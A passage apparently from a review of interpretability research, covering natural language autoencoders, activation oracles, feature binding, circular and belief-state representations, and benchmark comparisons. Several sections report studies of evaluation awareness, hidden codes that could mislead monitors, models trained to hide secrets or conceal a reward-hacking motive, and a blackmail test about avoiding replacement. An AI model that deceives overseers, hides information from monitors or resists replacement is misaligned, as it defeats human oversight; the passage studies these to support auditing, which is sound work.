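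One false word barely increases the reconstruction error because it moves the reconstruction almost at right angles to the existing error. The angle between the reconstruction and the true activation was already about 22 degrees. Changing one token to make a claim false moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees but increased that angle by only about 0.06 degrees. Light rewordings that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much.

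The 60.2% figure may be slightly too low, because the test assumed that the NLA's original descriptions were true. Some of them probably contained false claims, and there was no reason for the reconstructor to favor one false claim over another. But the test also gave the reconstructor the true activation for comparison, which a human reader of the description wouldn't have.

Dingeto reached a similar result by changing 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions one at a time. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them, although the descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2% is a lower bound, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend mostly on the gist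 of the descriptions.

### Hidden codes

The swapped shapes are a simple example of a private code, in which the verbaliser and reconstructor use words in a way that misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting descriptions without changing their meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. Summarising them lowered it much more, but a summary also removes information. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, an outside model rewrote descriptions. A rewrite typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting the description of another conversation did, but about one in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, for no apparent reason.

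These results make it unlikely that the NLAs' exact wording carries much hidden information. They are weaker evidence against the NLAs consistently using words with the wrong meanings. If someone rewrote "a red circle" as "a round red shape", a reconstructor that had learned to read circles as squares might still return the red square.

Dingeto tested for such codes in small models, using artificial stories with known facts, by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output. In all five runs of standard training, the original pair had learned to convey information through false statements. With the new reconstructor, the share of false statements in these positions that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements remained about as useful as before. This kind of training can therefore produce codes, although nobody has found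 one in the NLAs for large models.

### Editing a description

Another way to test a description is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet in which a man grabs a carrot, where earlier work on features had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes in advance. At the end of the first line, the NLA's descriptions for Opus 4.6 mentioned "rabbit" as a likely ending for the second. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and gave the original and edited descriptions to the reconstructor. They called the difference between the two reconstructions Δ and changed the model's activation h at the line break to

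h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. When it was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model as expected. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because a strong push towards "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the model had not yet planned one, or might just make "mouse" more likely everywhere.

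A second experiment avoided the problem of promoting a particular word. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The team edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would bring a penalty instead. Steering with the difference made the model choose odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers as the answer.

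Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* more cautiously suggests that the added vector works much like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer.

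### A description checked against an attribution graph

Evidence from another method is more convincing when it could have contradicted the description. When Opus 4.6 reported 491 although its rigged tool had returned 492, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used this stored answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with attribution graphs. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem, and its final answer drew on the stored answer more strongly than on the tool's result.

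The descriptions also mentioned deception and knowing that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The team inferred that the model had registered the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That inference is plausible, but the graph supports only the account of where the number came from.

Descriptions rarely state causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts to find which parts caused a model's unexpected behaviour. NLA descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But among the edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly connected that part of the prompt to the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor who infers a cause from a set of descriptions has usually supplied the connection and has to test it separately.

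### Suspicion of being tested

Auditors have no attribution graph to confirm many of the model beliefs they care about. One example, studied by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, is whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They took transcripts from seven alignment and nine capability evaluations and described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses in each transcript. A language model judged whether each description indicated awareness of a test, and its judgments agreed with those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions indicated awareness.

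By this measure, 10 of the 16 evaluations exceeded 5%, most of them without any voiced suspicion. The team ran the same procedure on 50 coding transcripts from real use and flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate in real use could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

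The team then tried to change how much the model suspected it was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness of being tested raised the NLA's measure and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several changes were small enough to be noise.

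These checks are good evidence that the descriptions respond to something that differs between tests and real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a state recording a benchmark's format, or how artificial a prompt looks, would respond to the same changes. On some capability evaluations, the descriptions named the benchmark. A benchmark's format is probably a reason to suspect a test, but a model could recognise the format without concluding that it is being tested.

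The measure also failed on a test of whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion on this test more often than the NLA detected it. One reason is that the method read only 50 tokens of responses thousands of tokens long. If suspicion were detectable at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss it in about 60% of transcripts. But descriptions of the tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it either, so reading more tokens might not have solved the problem.

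The percentages also don't measure the model's confidence that it is in a test. They depend heavily on the rule that a transcript counts as aware if the judge flags just one of its 50 descriptions. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and these errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't calibrated.

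They still see advantages in using an NLA over asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test. The question might prompt the model to connect clues it hadn't connected before, and a deceptive model might lie. An NLA's input is a single activation, with no question, which probably limits how much it can infer, but it can still misinterpret the activation.

### What a verbaliser leaves out

The blackmail test shows that a concern missing from the descriptions may still be present in the model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found a case where training made such omissions worse. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained activation oracles on these copies' activations.

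Instead, for the models that gave clues but avoided the word, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on one of these words tended to miss that word but not the other. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret.

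The information had reached the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's own late layers could still identify the hidden word far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23, the hidden word became more likely again. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training activation and so never helped distinguish between answers. The experiment covers only one model and five words, but it gives auditors a reason not to rely solely on a reader trained on the suspect model.

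NLA descriptions might similarly omit whatever all activations have in common, because the reconstructor adds a constant vector to every reconstruction. This vector can supply the shared content, so mentioning it would not improve the reconstruction. One remedy is to describe only what fine-tuning has changed. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this for models trained to hide a word, the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Further reinforcement learning on activation differences improved the results for models left out of that training.

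### Improving the descriptions

Some omissions occur because an NLA reads only one layer at one token. For six secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA found the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. They built a version that reads 28 layers at the same token and a weighted summary of activations at earlier tokens. Its reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24.

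The researchers also added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded claims that were true of the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate and made little else worse, except that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts they had added to the activations. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Vague descriptions contain fewer mistakes but are less useful to an auditor, so a low rate of false claims isn't enough to show that an NLA has improved.

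The combined changes improved most, but not all, of their test scores. One test was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a model to get a multiple-choice question wrong, which depends on what the model would have answered without the hint. Neither the new design nor longer training helped much on this test, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about the hint's effect.

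All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's historical period and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Training may replace details that help an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more. Developers who choose an NLA by its variance explained could therefore pick a version that is worse for auditing.

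Dingeto proposes training the target model to keep chosen information easy for a probe to read, instead of changing the verbaliser. In the artificial stories, new verbalisers then reported that information almost perfectly. In a small pretrained language model, they reported it correctly less than half the time, but an independent probe could distinguish their true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Auditors can therefore check claims without relying on reconstruction, but only claims about information that someone chose in advance.

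Auditors also need to know when to trust an activation oracle's answer, since oracles don't normally give a measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. If the auditor can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one works best. If the auditor instead has examples with known answers, rescaling the probability the oracle assigns to its own answer works as well as asking it twenty times, and requires asking only once.

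## What a list of active features leaves out

A list of active features can leave out which features belong to the same object. The features red, blue, square and circle are all active for a picture of a red square and a blue circle, but also for one of a blue square and a red circle. A verbaliser can express the difference in a sentence, though it may get details of the state wrong. If the activation is just the sum of the four features' directions, no method can use it to tell the two pictures apart.

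A list of active features doesn't show how those features relate to one another. Researchers call this the binding problem. The problem matters to auditors because, as *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) points out, a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, and only the roles differ. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) argues that feature-finding methods won't fully succeed until researchers understand how networks combine features to represent relationships.

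### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky (1990) proposed an early solution in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He was responding partly to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks cannot adequately represent structured things such as sentences. Smolensky describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. These products, arranged in a matrix, are the tensor product of the two vectors.

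Let the colours be fillers, with red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), and let the shapes be roles, with square as (1, 0) and circle as (0, 1). A red square gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and a blue circle gives the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a red circle and a blue square, the sum has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two pictures now have different matrices. A later layer can find the colour of the square by multiplying the matrix by the vector for "square". This gives (1, 0), or red, for the first picture and (0, 1), or blue, for the second.

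The roles have to be the right ones. If the roles were "colour" and "shape", with red filling the first and square the second, the two pictures would again have the same sum. Smolensky notes that the same happens with two-letter strings whose roles are "first letter" and "second letter", since "ax" plus "by" equals "ay" plus "bx" whatever vectors one chooses.

Each entry in the matrix is itself a feature, such as "red and square", so the activation is still a weighted sum of directions. But treating pairs as features gives up much of the economy that made features attractive. Wattenberg and Viégas note that m features become up to m² pairs, so a million features could become a trillion.

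Most of those pairs would never occur, but an SAE may also fail to learn some that do occur. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to get an entry, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. *PolySAE* (2026) tries to avoid separate entries for combinations by keeping an ordinary encoder and adding interactions between active entries to the decoder. Computing every product would take too much computation with tens of thousands of entries, so it computes the interactions in a smaller shared space.

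Matrix binding is a cheaper alternative. To represent an ordered pair (x, y), a network can use two fixed matrices, A and B, and store

r = Ax + By.

Applying a transformation A to the features of whichever animal is on top distinguishes a duck perched on a capybara from a capybara perched on a duck. Each feature needs only one direction per role, so m features need 2m directions to represent a pair. Attention layers do something similar when they copy information from an earlier token and transform it.

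An SAE trained on such activations would probably learn two entries for "duck", which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. These could mislead someone who wants to steer the model. Suppose a layer adds transformed information about the previous token to the current one, so that toxic content in the current token has one direction and toxic content in the previous token has another. A probe trained on the harmless last token of a prompt might find only the previous-token direction, even if the toxicity of the next word depended more on the current-token direction. The probe would predict toxicity well, but removing its direction might do little to prevent it. Wattenberg and Viégas offer this as a plausible mechanism and have not demonstrated it in a real model.

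### How language models keep track of roles

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether a list of words drawn from an activation preserves the roles in a sentence. They used a method from Anthropic that assigns each token in the vocabulary the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token. They took the 16 directions that best fitted each activation and called their weighted sum the workspace part. The sentences described pairs of people, such as a doctor treating a nurse or a nurse treating a doctor, in several grammatical forms. They then used a linear probe to predict whether a given person was the one acting.

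At the end of the sentence, probes on the full activation were right 98–99% of the time in all three models. Probes on the workspace part were right 57–59% of the time, slightly less often than probes on a random subspace of the same size. Probes on what remained after subtracting the workspace part were still right 95–98% of the time. So the models had stored the roles in a form a linear probe could read, but the list of words left them out. This result doesn't apply directly to SAEs, because an SAE's dictionary is much larger than a list of 16 words and might include entries for roles.

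The high scores came from probes trained and tested on the same pairs of people. When the researchers trained on two pairs and tested on a third, accuracy on the full activation fell to 28%, well below chance. They attribute this reversal to the probing setup, since it affected every part of the activation they tried. Still, the probes don't show that the models have a single direction for "the person acting" that works for everyone.

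The word directions may still help a model bind roles. In the largest Gemma model, removing the ten most active word directions at the person's token lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%. The model still did well at matching people to professional cues, and removing a random subspace had almost no effect. Dawlah and colleagues found no damage specific to roles in the other two models.

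A model could also store bindings by reference. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes the binding-ID hypothesis, in which a model tags each entity and its attribute with a shared ID, then answers a question about the entity by finding the attribute with the same ID. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that these IDs could be practically random, as long as different pairs in the same text get different ones. There might then be no pattern for an SAE to learn, and no description of the input would fit a given ID across texts.

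In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B texts such as one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, which puts Berlin at (2, 2), for the second person and the second relation. In the models' middle layers, the activations for the place names formed a grid, with the person's number along one direction and the relation's number along another. Two to five dimensions were enough to read off both numbers.

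The models also used the grid. When Dai and colleagues moved an activation from one cell towards another, the model's preferred answer changed to match. Disturbing activations within this subspace sharply reduced accuracy, but disturbing them in a random subspace had little effect. In a test where a text implied that the CEO was female, the method identified the right person from the activation for "female" 94% of the time, almost as often as when the facts fitted the stereotype. However, all the texts were synthetic, and the grid's position varied with their subject. A projection learned on one subject often transferred poorly to another until the researchers corrected for the average difference between the two sets of activations.

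One can't tell from the coordinates (2, 2) that the second person is Jose without also looking at the activation for his name. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models combine such positional signals with others, some of which depend on the words themselves. When the researchers blocked the final token's attention to the queried name and the token after it, accuracy fell to 6%. The model's answer depended on information passing between positions, which a list of features for one token would miss. A verbaliser that reads only one token could miss it too.

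### Circles

Features can also be hard to interpret one at a time because their strengths have meaning only in combination. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate alone doesn't distinguish these two days, but the pair of coordinates does. Moving two days later is a rotation rather than the addition of a fixed vector, since going from Monday to Wednesday adds (−1.22, 0.97) and Tuesday to Thursday adds (−1.52, −0.35).

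*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when such a structure counts as a single feature. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. The plane of the four coloured shapes is reducible because colour and shape vary independently. A set of dog breeds with one direction each is reducible because only one breed is active at a time. The circle of weekdays is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other (if the first is 1, the second must be 0) and most days need both. Real activations fit these definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely each candidate fits.

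To find candidates, they grouped SAE entries with similar directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. This revealed circles for weekdays and months in both GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B. In GPT-2, it also revealed a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, although it has both circles. The presence of a circle therefore doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

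In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues replaced one day's position on the circle with another's. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts so that no other trace of the original day could affect the answer. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle and found that the answer depended on the angle. Times between the labelled points also had positions on the circle, with "very late on Monday" lying closer to Tuesday.

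This is strong evidence that some models use a plane as a unit for some tasks, but it doesn't show how common such units are. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

### Curves in pieces

A concept manifold is a circle, curve or surface along which a model arranges the values of a concept such as temperature or colour. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways an SAE can represent one. It can capture a circle with a small fixed group of entries that span its plane. It can tile the circle, with a separate entry for each stretch, such as one per weekday. Or it can spread the circle over many overlapping entries, which they call dilution.

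Five kinds of SAE were trained on Llama 3.1 8B, and only those that explained at least 85% of the variance were kept. To rebuild a manifold well, these SAEs needed many more entries than the manifold has dimensions, which puts them in the diluted category. When the inputs were years, some entries were active for every tenth year, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. The entries together still held the information, but no single entry showed that the years form a sequence.

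The theory helps explain other problems with SAEs. There are many equally good ways to divide a curve into pieces, so different training runs may divide it differently, and some apparent feature splitting may have the same cause. Steering with a single entry may push the state off the curve to a point it would not normally reach. When Bhalla and colleagues instead moved the state gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

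One can try to put the pieces back together. Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each entry was active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1) on each token and fitted an Ising model from physics, in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The h terms account for how often each entry is active. After allowing for all the other entries, Jᵢⱼ is positive if two entries tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. Either sign can indicate a shared manifold. For example, the entries for Monday and Thursday may belong together because they are never active at once.

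Without labels, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed another for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurement. Engels and colleagues had instead grouped entries by the similarity of their directions. That approach failed in a comparison on three known manifolds, because entries for neighbouring stretches of a curve can point in different directions. The comparison used only three entries per manifold, and Engels and colleagues' method did find the weekday circle, so the two methods probably suit different cases. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping as a workaround until someone develops a method that looks for manifolds directly.

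### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A state can also record how uncertain a model is between several possibilities. Suppose one of three authors, A, B or C, wrote a text, and the model starts by giving them equal probabilities, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the next word is eight times as common in A's writing as in B's or C's, the probabilities become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the word after that is eight times as common in B's writing as in A's or C's, they become about (0.47, 0.47, 0.06).

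These three probabilities always add up to 1, so one can plot every belief as a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one author, and the point for probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ is

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the corners. This looks like an ordinary sum of features, but the features are alternatives. Someone who saw "author A" and "author B" active at equal strength might conclude that the two had written the text together.

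Small transformers do learn such triangles. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes an experiment by Shai and colleagues with sequences from a hidden Markov model, which moves randomly between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires a belief about the hidden state, and the transformers' final-layer activations linearly encoded something close to this belief. Distances in the triangle are meaningful because, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, two contexts that lead to nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions.

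Representing two sources of uncertainty doesn't always require a direction for every combination. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied sequences produced by two interacting agents. If the agents start out uncorrelated, the joint belief about them remains a tensor product of the separate beliefs. With three hidden states each, there are nine joint probabilities, but two coordinates per agent are enough to recover them. The transformers represented each agent's belief linearly and relied on these representations. The red square and blue circle are harder because separate descriptions of the colours and shapes don't show which colour goes with which shape.

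It is much less clear whether large models represent ordinary text this way, because nobody knows the hidden states behind it. A model might also predict well from the last few tokens without any such belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses this alternative as a baseline. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief geometries by grouping SAE entries and fitting a triangle or pyramid to each group's part of the activation, and found 13 candidates.

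A group of entries could form a triangle because its entries cover different parts of it, even if the group doesn't represent a mixture of beliefs. Levinson therefore tested whether the coordinates in the triangle predicted the next token's probabilities better than the best single entry did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. But several coordinates can predict better than one entry without representing a belief, and three random groups are a small control.

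Only one candidate also had an advantage in steering. Its corners seemed to stand for third-person, first-person and second-person text. Moving the state towards a corner produced the intended kind of text 42% of the time, compared with 36% for the best random group. In the interior of the triangle, where the model should be uncertain, the coordinates were worse predictors than a single entry. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

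Related shapes may occur in image models. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that DINOv2 represents each patch of an image as a sum of mixtures, for example one of animals, one of colours and one of textures. Attention produces this kind of sum, because each head outputs a weighted average, which can't fall outside the range of the values it averages, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together. A concept would then be a landmark that a state can approach, and pushing the state past the landmark would not make the concept any stronger.

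### Directions and distances

Mallory counts distances between activations, as well as directions, among the things that carry content in a transformer, because attention compares activations at different positions. Distances carry content only where an attention head uses them. An older recurrent network compresses a text into one running vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of different words, so the distances between those vectors would not represent anything, even if they happened to match relations in the world.

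Mallory distinguishes having a structure that mirrors the world from using that structure to represent the world. The weekday circle in GPT-2 mirrors the order of the days, but the model's near-chance answers provide no evidence that it uses that order. In Mistral, changing the angle on the circle changes the answer, so the arrangement plausibly represents the order.

In response to the philosopher Corey Maley, Mallory also dropped the requirement that each vehicle represent something different. Echo features would be an example of two vehicles with the same content.

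This pluralism fits the evidence better than the view that there is one correct unit, but it is hard to test. Moving an activation along a direction also changes its distance from other activations, so an ordinary steering experiment can't show whether the model used the direction or the distances. Experiments would have to change one while keeping the other as fixed as possible.

### What subspaces and groups can repair

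The circles contradict the view that every feature is a single direction. They are still compatible with shared units, because the same circle represents the weekdays in every prompt about them. Researchers lose nothing if they treat the plane as the unit and record both coordinates. The same applies to belief triangles, if large models have them. Regions with their own local directions could also follow a curve piece by piece. Grouping the entries of an existing SAE is a weaker solution, because the quality of the entries limits the quality of the groups.

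A list of separate active features doesn't show which features are bound together, but researchers can recover these bindings if the model stores roles or pairings along further directions. A subspace can represent them more compactly than a list with a separate entry for every combination. With five people and four relations, for example, Dai and colleagues' grid needs two coordinates instead of 20 entries.

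References are harder to repair because they are a problem for any shared unit with a fixed meaning. The coordinate for "second person" recurs across texts, but it refers to Jose in one and someone else in another. A description of one whole activation also leaves out the name unless the model has already copied it to that position. To find the name, an auditor has to read several positions together and work out which ones the model links. Dawlah and colleagues suggest testing natural language autoencoders on their sentences, which would show how often a description of a single activation gets the roles right.

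## How the methods compare on the same tasks

Much of the evidence so far comes from studies of one method at a time. A few studies have tested several methods on the same task, which makes it easier to compare features, regions and whole states. But the methods also differ in their training data and in how much they rely on labels, so a higher score doesn't always mean a method uses a better unit.

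### Changing one variable at a time

Shafran and colleagues tested their regions on two localisation tasks, in which a method has to find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. Like the causal-editing test of partly random dictionaries, the first task, RAVEL, tests whether a method can change one fact about a place, such as its continent, country or language, without changing the others. To change a fact, researchers copy the part that carries it from one place's activation, such as Cairo's, into another's.

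In the multiple-choice task, the variable is the position of the right answer in the list of options. Suppose the right answer is the first option, labelled A, in one question and the third option, labelled R, in another. Copying the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer C, the label of the first question's third option. If the model answers R, the method has copied the letter instead.

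For SAEs and regions, a mask trained on labelled examples selects what to swap, which is a set of dictionary entries for an SAE and a region and coordinates within it for the region method. The comparison also included principal components (PCA) and two supervised methods, DBM and DAS. DBM applies such a mask to the raw dimensions of the activation, while DAS uses the labels to learn the directions themselves. The table shows each method's accuracy in per cent.

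| Model and task | Regions | SAE | PCA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 85.7 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 64.0 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 60.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 80.2 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 81.6 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 67.3 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
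| Llama, country | 62.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 70.5 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Regions did better than SAEs on all eight tasks and slightly better than DAS on the two continent tasks. DAS did best on the other six. Like the SAEs, DAS uses directions that stay the same for every input, so its scores suggest that useful directions exist and that the SAEs failed to isolate them.

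Shafran and colleagues then repeated the tests on Gemma using only the regions' centres. The RAVEL scores hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39. They conclude that an activation's region captures the facts about places, while the position of an answer depends on variation within regions. Similarly, the centres of the red and blue regions encoded colour but not shape.

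In another control, Shafran and colleagues fitted a single factor analyser, which amounts to one region covering all the activations, and it matched the full method on RAVEL. The centres alone are therefore enough for this task, and so is one set of global directions, so RAVEL doesn't show that the model organises these facts by region. On multiple choice, the single factor analyser scored 35% in both models, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that harder variables require local directions. But PCA also uses one set of directions for all inputs, and it scored 77.9% and 74.3% in the two models. The single factor analyser may have failed because it had at most 50 directions, not because they were global.

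The regions also had an advantage in their training data. For these tests, Shafran and colleagues fitted new models, with between 25 and 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training examples instead of using their large models of ordinary text. The SAEs were general-purpose dictionaries, which have to divide their entries among everything in ordinary text. This difference probably explains part of the gap.

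The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of unit. On the multiple-choice task with Gemma, regions rose from a score of 36 to 80 between two neighbouring layers about two-thirds of the way through the model, and SAEs rose from 44 to 65. SAEs scored higher in most earlier layers. On the continent task, regions usually did better, but in one early layer they scored 56 and SAEs scored 67.

### Steering towards a concept

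Steering tests instead measure how well a method makes a concept appear in the model's output without spoiling the text. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" in reply to everything.

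Prompting the model to include the concept gave the best average, 0.894. ReFT-r1 scored highest among the methods that add a direction to the activation, with 0.543. It learns a direction from labelled texts by training it to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time. Difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it, scored 0.239. For the red and blue pictures, this method would give (6, 0). SAE entries scored 0.165. All three methods use one direction per concept, so their scores differ because of how they find that direction.

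Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detected the same concepts in text. The SAE entry whose label matched the concept had an average AUROC of 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the best entry instead raised the average to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors, with an AUROC of 0.940, but had one of the lowest steering scores, 0.098. This fits the theoretical point that the direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction for writing it. A simple classifier that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so methods may score well on the detection test mostly by recognising typical vocabulary.

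The concepts came from the automatic labels of SAE entries. Wu and colleagues warn that these labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract patterns, so some of the SAEs' poor results may be due to bad labels. An entry that steers well towards something other than its label would fail the test.

Shafran and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 that included regions. The models had no instruction to follow. They continued the words "I think that", and a language model scored the continuations for concept and fluency. Steering towards a region's centre did better than steering with an SAE entry in most settings. The median score was roughly twice as high in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. Using more regions did not consistently improve the scores. Prompting and ReFT-r1 again beat all the unsupervised methods.

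The regions scored higher overall because of their concept scores. Their text was usually a little less fluent, with an average fluency of 0.86 for the largest set of regions in Gemma's later layer, compared with 1.00 for the SAE. The two methods also steered towards different concepts. Shafran and colleagues randomly sampled 250 regions, each with a description of its typical contexts, and 250 SAE entries, each with its label from Neuronpedia. A region for film genres may be an easier target than an entry for a rare use of a comma. The gap between the averages may also be smaller than the gap between the medians. In a preliminary test on 100 regions and 100 entries from Gemma's later layer, the regions averaged 0.24 and the entries 0.195, on a scale that goes up to 2.

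In the same preliminary test, each unit worked best with a different kind of intervention. Moving the state part of the way to a region's centre gave the 0.24, but adding the centre to the state as if it were a direction gave only 0.124. For SAE entries, adding the direction worked slightly better than moving towards it. This makes sense because a centre is a point in activation space that the state can move towards, while a direction is a displacement to add to the state.

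None of these scores is strong evidence about which unit a model uses internally, since prompting wins without identifying any unit.

### Finding a hidden motive

The goal of an audit is to find something that nobody has specified in advance, so open descriptions should have an advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the model with a hidden motive that they used to compare layers, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and another was an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

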